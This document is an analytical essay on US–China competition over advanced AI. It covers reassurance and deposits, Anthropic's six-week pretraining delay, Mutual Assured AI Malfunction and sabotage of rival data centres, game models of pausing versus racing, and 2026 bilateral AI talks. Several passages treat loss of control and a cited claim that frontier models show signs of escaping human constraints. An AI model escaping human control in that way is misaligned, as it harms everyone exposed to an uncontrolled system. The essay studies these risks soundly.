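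A rival's uncertainty about AI makes reassurance easier. Suppose the rival sees only a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first. With the same values of c and V, the rival could tolerate a 20% chance that a dominant United States would exploit it, instead of 5%. A promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

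Patell and Guest suggest several ways to make the promise harder to break. One is for Congress to demand a say before any first strike, which would limit what a new president could do alone. The wording would matter, though. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, but a strike using AI might be shorter and involve no soldiers.

The United States could also give a third party a deposit that it would forfeit if it broke the promise. It could, for instance, keep many of its AI chips in another country, where American companies could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach, much as under Plan A. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth at least 20. It would also add risk, because in the model a state that was attacked anyway would lose the deposit on top of its losses from the attack.

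A powerful state might take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest reply that it would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. They also suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

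More ambitiously, the United States could build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. But developers cannot yet make systems refuse reliably, and a rival would also need proof that no other powerful system existed in secret, which would require the kind of access that governments fear granting.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

A foreign government might read a recent delay at the American company Anthropic as a signal of restraint. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude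 model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and other safety projects.

Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, which proposed Plan A, estimates that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that research continues during the pause, and adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly.

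Both descriptions can be true, since a model can arrive six weeks late while the research behind it loses very little time. But a rival worried about a breakout would care more about the research. A three-day delay is less than 2% of a six-month lead, so a company determined to win could easily accept it. Better security for the weights would even help the company stay ahead, by making its models harder to steal.

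Investors apparently did not see a large sacrifice either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. This is weak evidence, because the shares had fallen the week before and Amodei announced other measures at the same time.

One of those measures could have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Lifland estimates that the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it applied the whole time AI was taking over that research. But Anthropic calls the rule an experiment and could drop it at any time.

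Announcing such a delay would give a foreign government more evidence about Anthropic, which made the decision, than about the American government. Suppose the foreign government thinks Washington is equally likely to want a joint pause or to want to win. Suppose also, using invented figures, that it thinks an American company would announce such a delay with a probability of 30% in the first case and 25% in the second. The announcement should then raise its estimate that Washington wants a joint pause from 50% to about 55%.

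Foreign officials sometimes treat companies as part of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American power. A company's progress therefore alarms such officials more than its caution reassures them. The company's government may be able to take over what it has built, but neither that government nor competing companies have to keep its promises.

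Amodei also rejected a general pause in the same essay, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was trying to make the race safer but still intended the United States to win it.

Lifland would prefer that the United States make a much larger sacrifice. It would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race, the United States would resume work as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles Kydd's first round, because the United States would give up part of its lead but could respond if China exploited the pause. Whether the pause would convince Beijing depends on whether an American government bent on winning could risk the same pause.

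A law could be stronger evidence of restraint than a company's voluntary delay. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that the waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if it took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. The rule would bind every frontier developer in the United States, and later leaders would have to repeal it openly or be seen to ignore it. China would still need evidence that the companies were obeying it.

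## The view that a threat of sabotage can replace trust

A government that can't inspect its rival and doesn't believe its signals may still be able to wreck the rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this ability could deter both sides from a breakout even if neither trusts the other. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

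### Why a threat might succeed where a promise fails

Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that controlled it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. A voluntary moratorium would not remove the danger, because each side would fear that the other was working in secret. They therefore expect that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait.

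If both governments expect this, racing for dominance becomes unappealing. The threat lowers T, the payoff from advancing alone, because the rival would disable the project before it was finished. The injured state responds to cheating by stopping the cheater's research, rather than by restarting its own as in Gan's model.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states could carry out the threat. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state also doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, as it does under mutual assured destruction, because the aim is to stop a project before it succeeds.

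In their account, this standoff arises by default, but governments have to maintain it. They would discuss which projects they could not tolerate and agree on a ladder of responses, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that a rival could no longer stop them. They would also let each other verify what their data centres were doing.

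*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it advocates attacks, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, could not tell whether it was predicting this standoff or recommending it. A defender of the paper replied beneath their essay that the paper could have been clearer but did both. By the defender's account, it claims that states can already cripple each other's projects and may have reason to, and it recommends that they keep things that way as the technology changes.

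### Why the threat still depends on information

The threat of sabotage removes the need to trust a rival's promises, but a government still has to know when to act. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies this problem in preventive war. It points out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. Many theorists, including Powell, treat such a shift as enough to cause war, but if a rival can see the investment, the threat of war deters it and peace holds. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence.

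A simple game with invented figures shows how. A state loses 1 by trying to build a secret weapon, gains 20 if it completes the weapon, and loses 10 if its rival attacks. The rival loses 10 by attacking, but the attack prevents a loss of 100 if the weapon programme is real. If the programme is real, the rival finds proof 60% of the time, and it never finds false proof.

If the rival attacked only when it had proof, the state would gain 1 on average by arming (0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 − 1), so it would arm. If the state always armed, the rival would attack even without proof, and the state would no longer gain by arming. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The state arms about 22% of the time, and when the rival finds no proof, it attacks half the time. Nine in ten of those attacks hit a state that was not arming. If the rival could find proof more than about 63% of the time, the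 state would not gain by arming, and the attacks without proof would stop.

Reducing what a rival loses by attacking does not help an innocent state. If the rival lost 5 instead of 10 by attacking, 19 in 20 of its attacks without proof would hit a state that was not arming. An attacker loses much less through covert sabotage than through war, which makes the threat easier to believe but also makes it easier to act on weak evidence.

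### Deciding whether to strike

Intelligence about AI would often fall short of proof. Suppose a government sees a 5% chance that its rival has a covert project. Its intelligence service would have an 80% chance of raising an alarm if the project existed and a 10% chance if it did not. In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a covert project, and 40 of those would set off an alarm. Of the 950 cases without one, 95 would also set off an alarm. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a covert project from 5% to 40/135, or about 30%.

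If L is the loss that a strike would avoid when the project is real, and c is the cost of striking, a strike pays only if

0.296 × L > c,

which means that L must be more than about 3.4 times c.

| Change to the example | Chance that the project is real | How many times its cost a strike must save |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30% | 3.4 |
| Every covert project sets off an alarm | 34% | 2.9 |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 2% | 68% | 1.5 |
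| The initial chance is 1% instead of 5% | 7% | 13.4 |
| A second, independent source also raises an alarm | 77% | 1.3 |
| A strike has only a 50% chance of working | 30% | 6.8 |

In this example, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every project. Waiting for a second source also helps if the response window is long enough and the two sources do not share a mistake.

The condition does little to restrain a government that believes losing the race would mean total defeat. Even if no alarm sounds, there is still a 1.2% chance of a covert project, so a strike is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss about 87 times as great as the harm the government would suffer from striking. The premise that a rival's superintelligence would be intolerable makes the threat of sabotage believable, but it therefore also justifies striking on very little evidence.

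Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the loss would be so large. The leader's advantage might stay small, its rival might steal the finished system, and nuclear forces might remain able to retaliate. The paper's defender replied that the gap in capabilities is what matters, and that a lead of a few months could become a large gap if AI began to speed up its own development.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the example, a government that always struck after an alarm would hit a guilty rival 80% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time, so the rival would have a strong reason to stay innocent. If the false alarm rate rose to 50%, staying innocent would protect the rival much less.

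### Where to draw the line

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The first three are that a rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing a red line, that the other side can monitor that line, and that it can explain the line clearly.

Hendrycks proposes as one such line an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Companies already use AI in research, and MIRI expects AI's contribution to grow smoothly. A state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, which critics call salami slicing. MIRI adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, that developers cannot predict how much better, and that they can improve it further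 after training. The line also comes very late, and if a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals might not respond in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If the time turns out to be shorter, the same inspections could support earlier lines. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid.

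That comparison only partly answers the objection. The American threat is ambiguous about how the United States would respond, but everyone would notice if the grid went down. With AI, the rival may not know whether the forbidden event has happened. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a government could learn from early, milder sabotage that it had gone too far. They also say the threat works even if nobody can trace the sabotage. But a company whose training run fails for no obvious reason learns little about whether it crossed a line, or which one, so sabotage meant as a warning may have to be traceable.

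### What a watching state could miss

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two opposite mistakes. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, American analysts might wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips and miss a new algorithm that mattered more. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors and surprised senior officials in Washington.

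Closer monitoring can also help spies steal a project's methods, not just learn how advanced it is. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its progress or spread false information about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. States would be tempted to attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This is a fair reply to critics who blame the proposal for the whole danger, but it does not show that the proposal reduces the danger. That depends on whether governments would get better information under it.

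They expect the threat to produce that information, because a government could demand inspections and threaten sabotage if its rival refused. MIRI finds this circular, because the government would need the inspections to know whether its rival had crossed the line that justified the threat. The government could instead threaten its rival over the refusal itself, which anyone can observe, but it would then have to be willing to attack ordinary data centres or other assets without evidence that they were dangerous. The rival would also have to open its facilities to a state that was publicly preparing to disable them, which worsens the transparency–security trade-off.

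### Rebuilding after an attack

Sabotage may not stop a project for long. Developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version, replace hardware or move the work elsewhere. MIRI's essay reports that in two strategy exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The sample is small, and the players followed rules and assumptions that someone else chose.

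If a government threatens only to stop a rival's project, which strategists call deterrence by denial, its sabotage has to be very reliable when the prize is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence is worth 100 to the rival and an attempt costs 5. If sabotage would stop the attempt 90% of the time, trying is still worth 10 on average, twice what it costs. Sabotage would have to work more than 95% of the time to deter the attempt.

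Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related point from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. Rehman and his colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may decide to continue and risk sabotage. To deter such a state, its rival would have to threaten further punishment, which MIRI warns is more likely to escalate.

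Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the arrangement can be useful without stopping every project. A state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, leaving less for research, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They now describe MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime that is more stable and easier to verify. Sabotage that only causes delay could serve this aim, which is more modest than permanent deterrence. But much of the benefit depends on governments using the time to agree on inspections.

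### Who would deter whom

An attack on a rival's AI project might also start a war. In the strike example, suppose that L is 100, and that a strike causes a loss of 5 and could lead to a war causing a further loss of 100. After a single alarm, a strike is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below about 25%. If the strike has only a 50% chance of disabling the project, the limit falls to about 10%.

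Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might leave an American project alone because they prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same American threat as proof that ambiguous deterrence works. If that threat protects the power grid, it might also protect data centres, and China's threat to disable them would then be a much weaker deterrent.

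Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. They say seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotaging such a project would then be self-defence. They compare this to American action to stop Iran developing nuclear weapons. But unlike the United States and China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Governments also widely accept that a bomb programme is dangerous, while Wildeford and Delaney note that most people still see AI training as legitimate and missile attacks on data centres as outrageous.

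The danger also depends on which kinds of attack remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing, but warns that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missile strikes will be left, which it calls "dangerously unstable". The paper's defender agrees that AI projects may in future have to be left vulnerable on purpose, and suggests that a state might threaten any rival that tried to build a large underground data centre. This conflicts with ordinary security. When Anthropic makes its models harder to steal, it protects them from criminals, but it may also leave a foreign government with fewer options short of force.

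### Earlier lines or stronger defences

MIRI would keep the threat but apply it much earlier, for example to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute needed for frontier development. A rival could see these more easily than a change in how a company does its research, and would have more time to act. This resembles the international moratorium that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Acting this early, like banning all large data centres, would prevent a great deal of harmless AI.

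Two of the RAND critics have since argued for resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The reassurance that Patell and Guest study would also reduce a rival's motive to strike first.

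If a country could withstand whatever a more advanced rival did with its AI, it would have less to lose by waiting. In the strike example, L might then fall below 3.4 times c, and an alarm would no longer justify an attack. But making AI projects themselves resilient works against MAIM, because a rival can't stop a breakout by sabotaging a data centre that can survive the sabotage.

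## Do both governments prefer a joint pause to winning?

The race is a trust dilemma only if both governments would rather have a joint pause (C) than win while the other holds back (T). Katzke and Futerman argue that rational governments should prefer the pause, but actual governments may weigh the dangers differently.

### When a pause is in a state's interest

In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Four quantities determine which choice is better. The capability gap is how far one state leads the other in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage is how much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, on a scale from 0, where the loser does just as well, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of losing control is the harm an uncontrolled system would do to both states, relative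 to the value of a safe win. Technical uncertainty is doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and how much capability it would take. When this doubt is small, the state that leads usually wins, even if its lead is slight.

A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth 0 minus the cost of losing control. If that cost is 3, catastrophe is worth −3, so going from a safe loss to catastrophe is three times as bad as going from a safe win to a safe loss.

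Suppose the two states are evenly matched and technical uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so C is 0.5. A state that races alone raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but 15% of its wins end in catastrophe. T is then about 0.69 minus 0.12 times the cost of losing control. Once that cost exceeds 1.6, T is below C and neither state wants to break a joint pause.

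Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. It cuts a state's chance of winning to 18% and lowers the overall chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. The harm from losing control has to exceed 8.9 for such a pause to be worthwhile.

In general, a state prefers to keep a joint pause if

cost of losing control ≥ (Wq/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

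cost of losing control ≥ (Wq(1 − r)/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1) − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, r is the risk of catastrophe from racing, and σ is technical uncertainty. The two conditions produce four outcomes. The table shows how harmful losing control must be for each to occur, in an even race and in one where the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice.

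| Outcome | What the states do | Even race | Leader wins 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.0 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.7 |

The prisoner's dilemma falls under Preemption. In the Trust range, the reassurance each state needs drops quickly as the danger grows. At a cost of 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to pause too, but at a cost of 5, a 20% likelihood is enough.

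A state with a large lead can pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower may see that pause as its best opportunity, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If the cost is above 3.7, even the follower prefers to pause, so neither state has to trust the other.

A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. In an even race, reducing that advantage from 1 to 0.7 moves the Trust range down to 0.8–5.9. Doubling technical uncertainty moves the range to 0.8–2.2, because a head start is then less likely to decide the race.

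The pause in this model ends with one state building superintelligence at no risk of catastrophe, so each side keeps its chance of winning. A longer moratorium might leave nobody with superintelligence for decades. If a government valued that world at 0.3 rather than 0.5, it would want to break the pause unless the harm from losing control was above 3.2, twice the limit in the table. An ambitious government could therefore support a short pause for safety research and reject an indefinite one.

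### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes on that scale. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Given these figures, 15% is a reasonable middle value, but it doesn't follow from any one of them.

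The surveys also cover the overall risk from advanced AI, while the model should use only the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. Some of the overall risk might remain after a pause, in which case the model overstates what a pause would achieve. A government's choice also depends on its own estimate of the risk, which could be far from the researchers' figure.

The model also uses the 15% for how much speed a state gains by neglecting safety, so lowering it reduces that gain as well as the risk. The next table keeps the even race and shows what happens if the speed gain stays the same as in the main example.

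| Risk of catastrophe from racing | Trust range when speed rises with risk, as in the model | Trust range when speed stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 to 5.2 | 6.8 to 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 to 8.9 | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 to 21.3 | 0.3 to 3.1 |

A government that thinks racing gives it a large head start and adds only a 5% risk of losing control would break a joint pause, unless it considered losing control nearly seven times as bad as the difference between winning and losing safely. Someone who equates losing control with human extinction may easily accept that ratio. A leader who considers defeat by the rival as bad as extinction sees losing control as no worse than losing the race, and in an even race would rather win than pause at any of these levels of risk.

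Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. They cite open letters by researchers, polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. But most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The evidence is stronger for rising concern among researchers and the American public than for a lasting change in what either government wants.

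### Two models from RAND

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar dividing line with a simpler model. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. Coming first is worth A, and coming second is worth B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, such as the risk of losing control or of a war.

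The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > shared cost,

and a trust dilemma if the shared cost is larger. The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. Suppose that A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. The gain is then 0.2 × 60, or 12. A shared cost of 10 would leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 24 they would be in a trust dilemma, and each should be cautious if it saw at least a 50% chance that the other would be. In this model, the trust threshold is simply the gain divided by the shared cost.

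Despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues do not find that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. They disagree with Roussel and colleagues mainly about what a country should do once its rival is racing. For Abraham and colleagues, accelerating is always the better reply, because both countries face the full shared danger as soon as one accelerates, even if the cautious one wins, so a second racer adds no danger. Roussel and colleagues make the danger depend on how the winner behaved, so a country that pauses still makes catastrophe a little less likely, which is why only their model includes Safe Harmony. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one.

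They also study a race over many rounds, in which AI earns ordinary returns until AGI arrives. In one version, each country fixes its strategy at the start. Joint caution is then easier to sustain if cautious development earns more along the way, and harder if faster development does, which could easily be the case. In the example above, suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more per round than it would under joint caution. The shared cost would have to exceed 21, rather than 12, to make joint caution stable. Commercial profits could therefore keep the countries in a prisoner's dilemma even if the prize for reaching AGI first did not justify the danger.

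In another version, each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. The threat can keep both cautious when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and joint caution leaves both better off than a joint race. As AGI gets closer, less time is left to punish cheating, so the threat deters less. It also fails if a country can't tell that its rival has accelerated.

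Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a more hostile situation. In a single round between the United States and China, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. The competition gets worse when the game includes repeated rounds, the chance of a preemptive strike, or "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring.

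Abraham and colleagues predict cooperation only if the returns and the timing are right, so their finding conflicts less with Root's on repeated rounds than it seems to. The two RAND studies agree about shared danger. When Root includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI, cooperation can become possible.

All three models can therefore produce a race or a basis for restraint, depending largely on how the danger compares with the prize. None of them measures what American or Chinese leaders believe about the danger or the prize.

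### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have at least begun to discuss the danger. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place that September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

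Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and afterwards both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council used the term "AI" and said the exchange would be "in November 2026".

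Neither announcement set a limit on development or a way to check compliance, and neither defined the incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that in the middle of that month the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

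Chinese negotiators apparently wanted to settle some of this at the next session. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, which had spoken to people involved in the talks, listed practical steps. The two sides could define what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it doesn't. Shared definitions would help with verification later, since a government can't easily accuse its rival of crossing a line that the two haven't defined in the same way.

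US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan involved no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Exchanging test methods would be useful even to governments that intended to keep racing.

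Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

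It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for November. Xiong doesn't mention it, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month. So the clearest result on AI from the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding about how armed forces use the technology. A government could honour that understanding fully while racing to build the most capable system, and Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding.

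### How each government describes its aims

American officials have openly said they want to stay ahead. The White House called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and Berkowitz reports that Trump has described beating China as the main thing that matters. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

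The administration also opposes international rules that could support a pause. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, who welcomes dialogue but warns that it must not "drift toward global governance". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump repeated his opposition to global AI regulation at the summit in Shenzhen.

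These statements suggest that Washington would rather win than accept a joint pause, but they don't prove it. Bessent's argument is about defence. A government that would join a reliable pause could make the same argument if it thought none was available, because in both games a state should race when its rival is racing. A government could also reject global regulation and still accept a bilateral agreement. Even so, American officials have had many chances to say they would stop if China did, and they have mostly talked about leadership instead.

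Chinese officials put more emphasis on control and cooperation. In September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

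The essay is more informative than a diplomatic speech because *Qiushi* is written largely for the party's own officials. If they come to share its view, Beijing will see losing control of AI as more harmful, which favours restraint in all three models. But a party that fears uncontrolled AI could also conclude that it must build a controllable version first.

China's appeals are also harder to interpret because it is behind in the race, and a trailing state has reason to want the leader to slow down whether or not it intends to slow down too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the follower is also harder to hold to a pause than the leader. The model is relevant to the United States as well. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. A government confident of so large a lead would have less to lose by pausing. If it still preferred to race, it would have to think the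 danger was small or its lead was less secure than it claimed.

Company leaders have gone further than either government. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, said that they would favour a pause if everyone joined. They therefore prefer a joint pause to a joint race (C to R), but so do players in a prisoner's dilemma. To show that they were in a trust dilemma, they would also have to prefer the joint pause to winning while everyone else held back, and keep to it when they could cheat safely. They also speak for companies, whose costs and rewards differ from a state's. Anthropic's later six-week delay was a small step that it took without waiting for others.

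The official statements have the same gap. Leaders who call for cooperation or warn of shared danger are usually comparing a world with restraint to a world without it. They seldom say what they would do if their rival stopped and they could secretly continue.

### Why each side doubts the other

Americans who distrust China point to its behaviour towards American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI. If he is right, China could use a pause to copy what American laboratories had built, which would shrink the American lead that makes a pause tolerable.

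In China, the main complaint is about chips. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen summit, accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including on chips that Chinese companies can rent remotely in foreign data centres. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted a dialogue to manage accidents while it secured its lead.

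Neither complaint shows what the accused government wants. A government would restrict its rival's chips whether it wanted to win or feared being left behind, and it might steal research for either reason. Whatever the motive, these acts make a pause less likely because they give the other side a reason to expect a race.

Governments are also less united than the models assume. Bessent had earlier said that he and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, differed on chip restrictions, though he played this down after the summit. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders are competing in elections as well as with China, which can pull policy away from the country's long-term interest. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected shifting politics in Washington to test the improved relationship. To judge American preferences, a Chinese government has to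 work out whose preferences will matter when an agreement comes under strain.

### Why public statements reveal so little

Most cooperative statements are weak evidence that a government wants a joint pause, because a government that means to race would make them too. As an invented example, suppose foreign analysts think a government is equally likely to want a pause or to want to win. They expect it to call for human control of AI with a probability of 95% if it wants a pause and 90% if it wants to win. When it makes that call, the analysts should raise the probability that it wants a pause from 50% to only 51%.

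Tough statements are also ambiguous, because a president who would accept a joint pause may still talk about winning to please voters, encourage investors or bargain for better terms. A friendlier tone from Beijing does not necessarily mean a stronger preference for restraint either, since the most aggressive governments in Baliga and Sjöström's scheme also announce "Dove".

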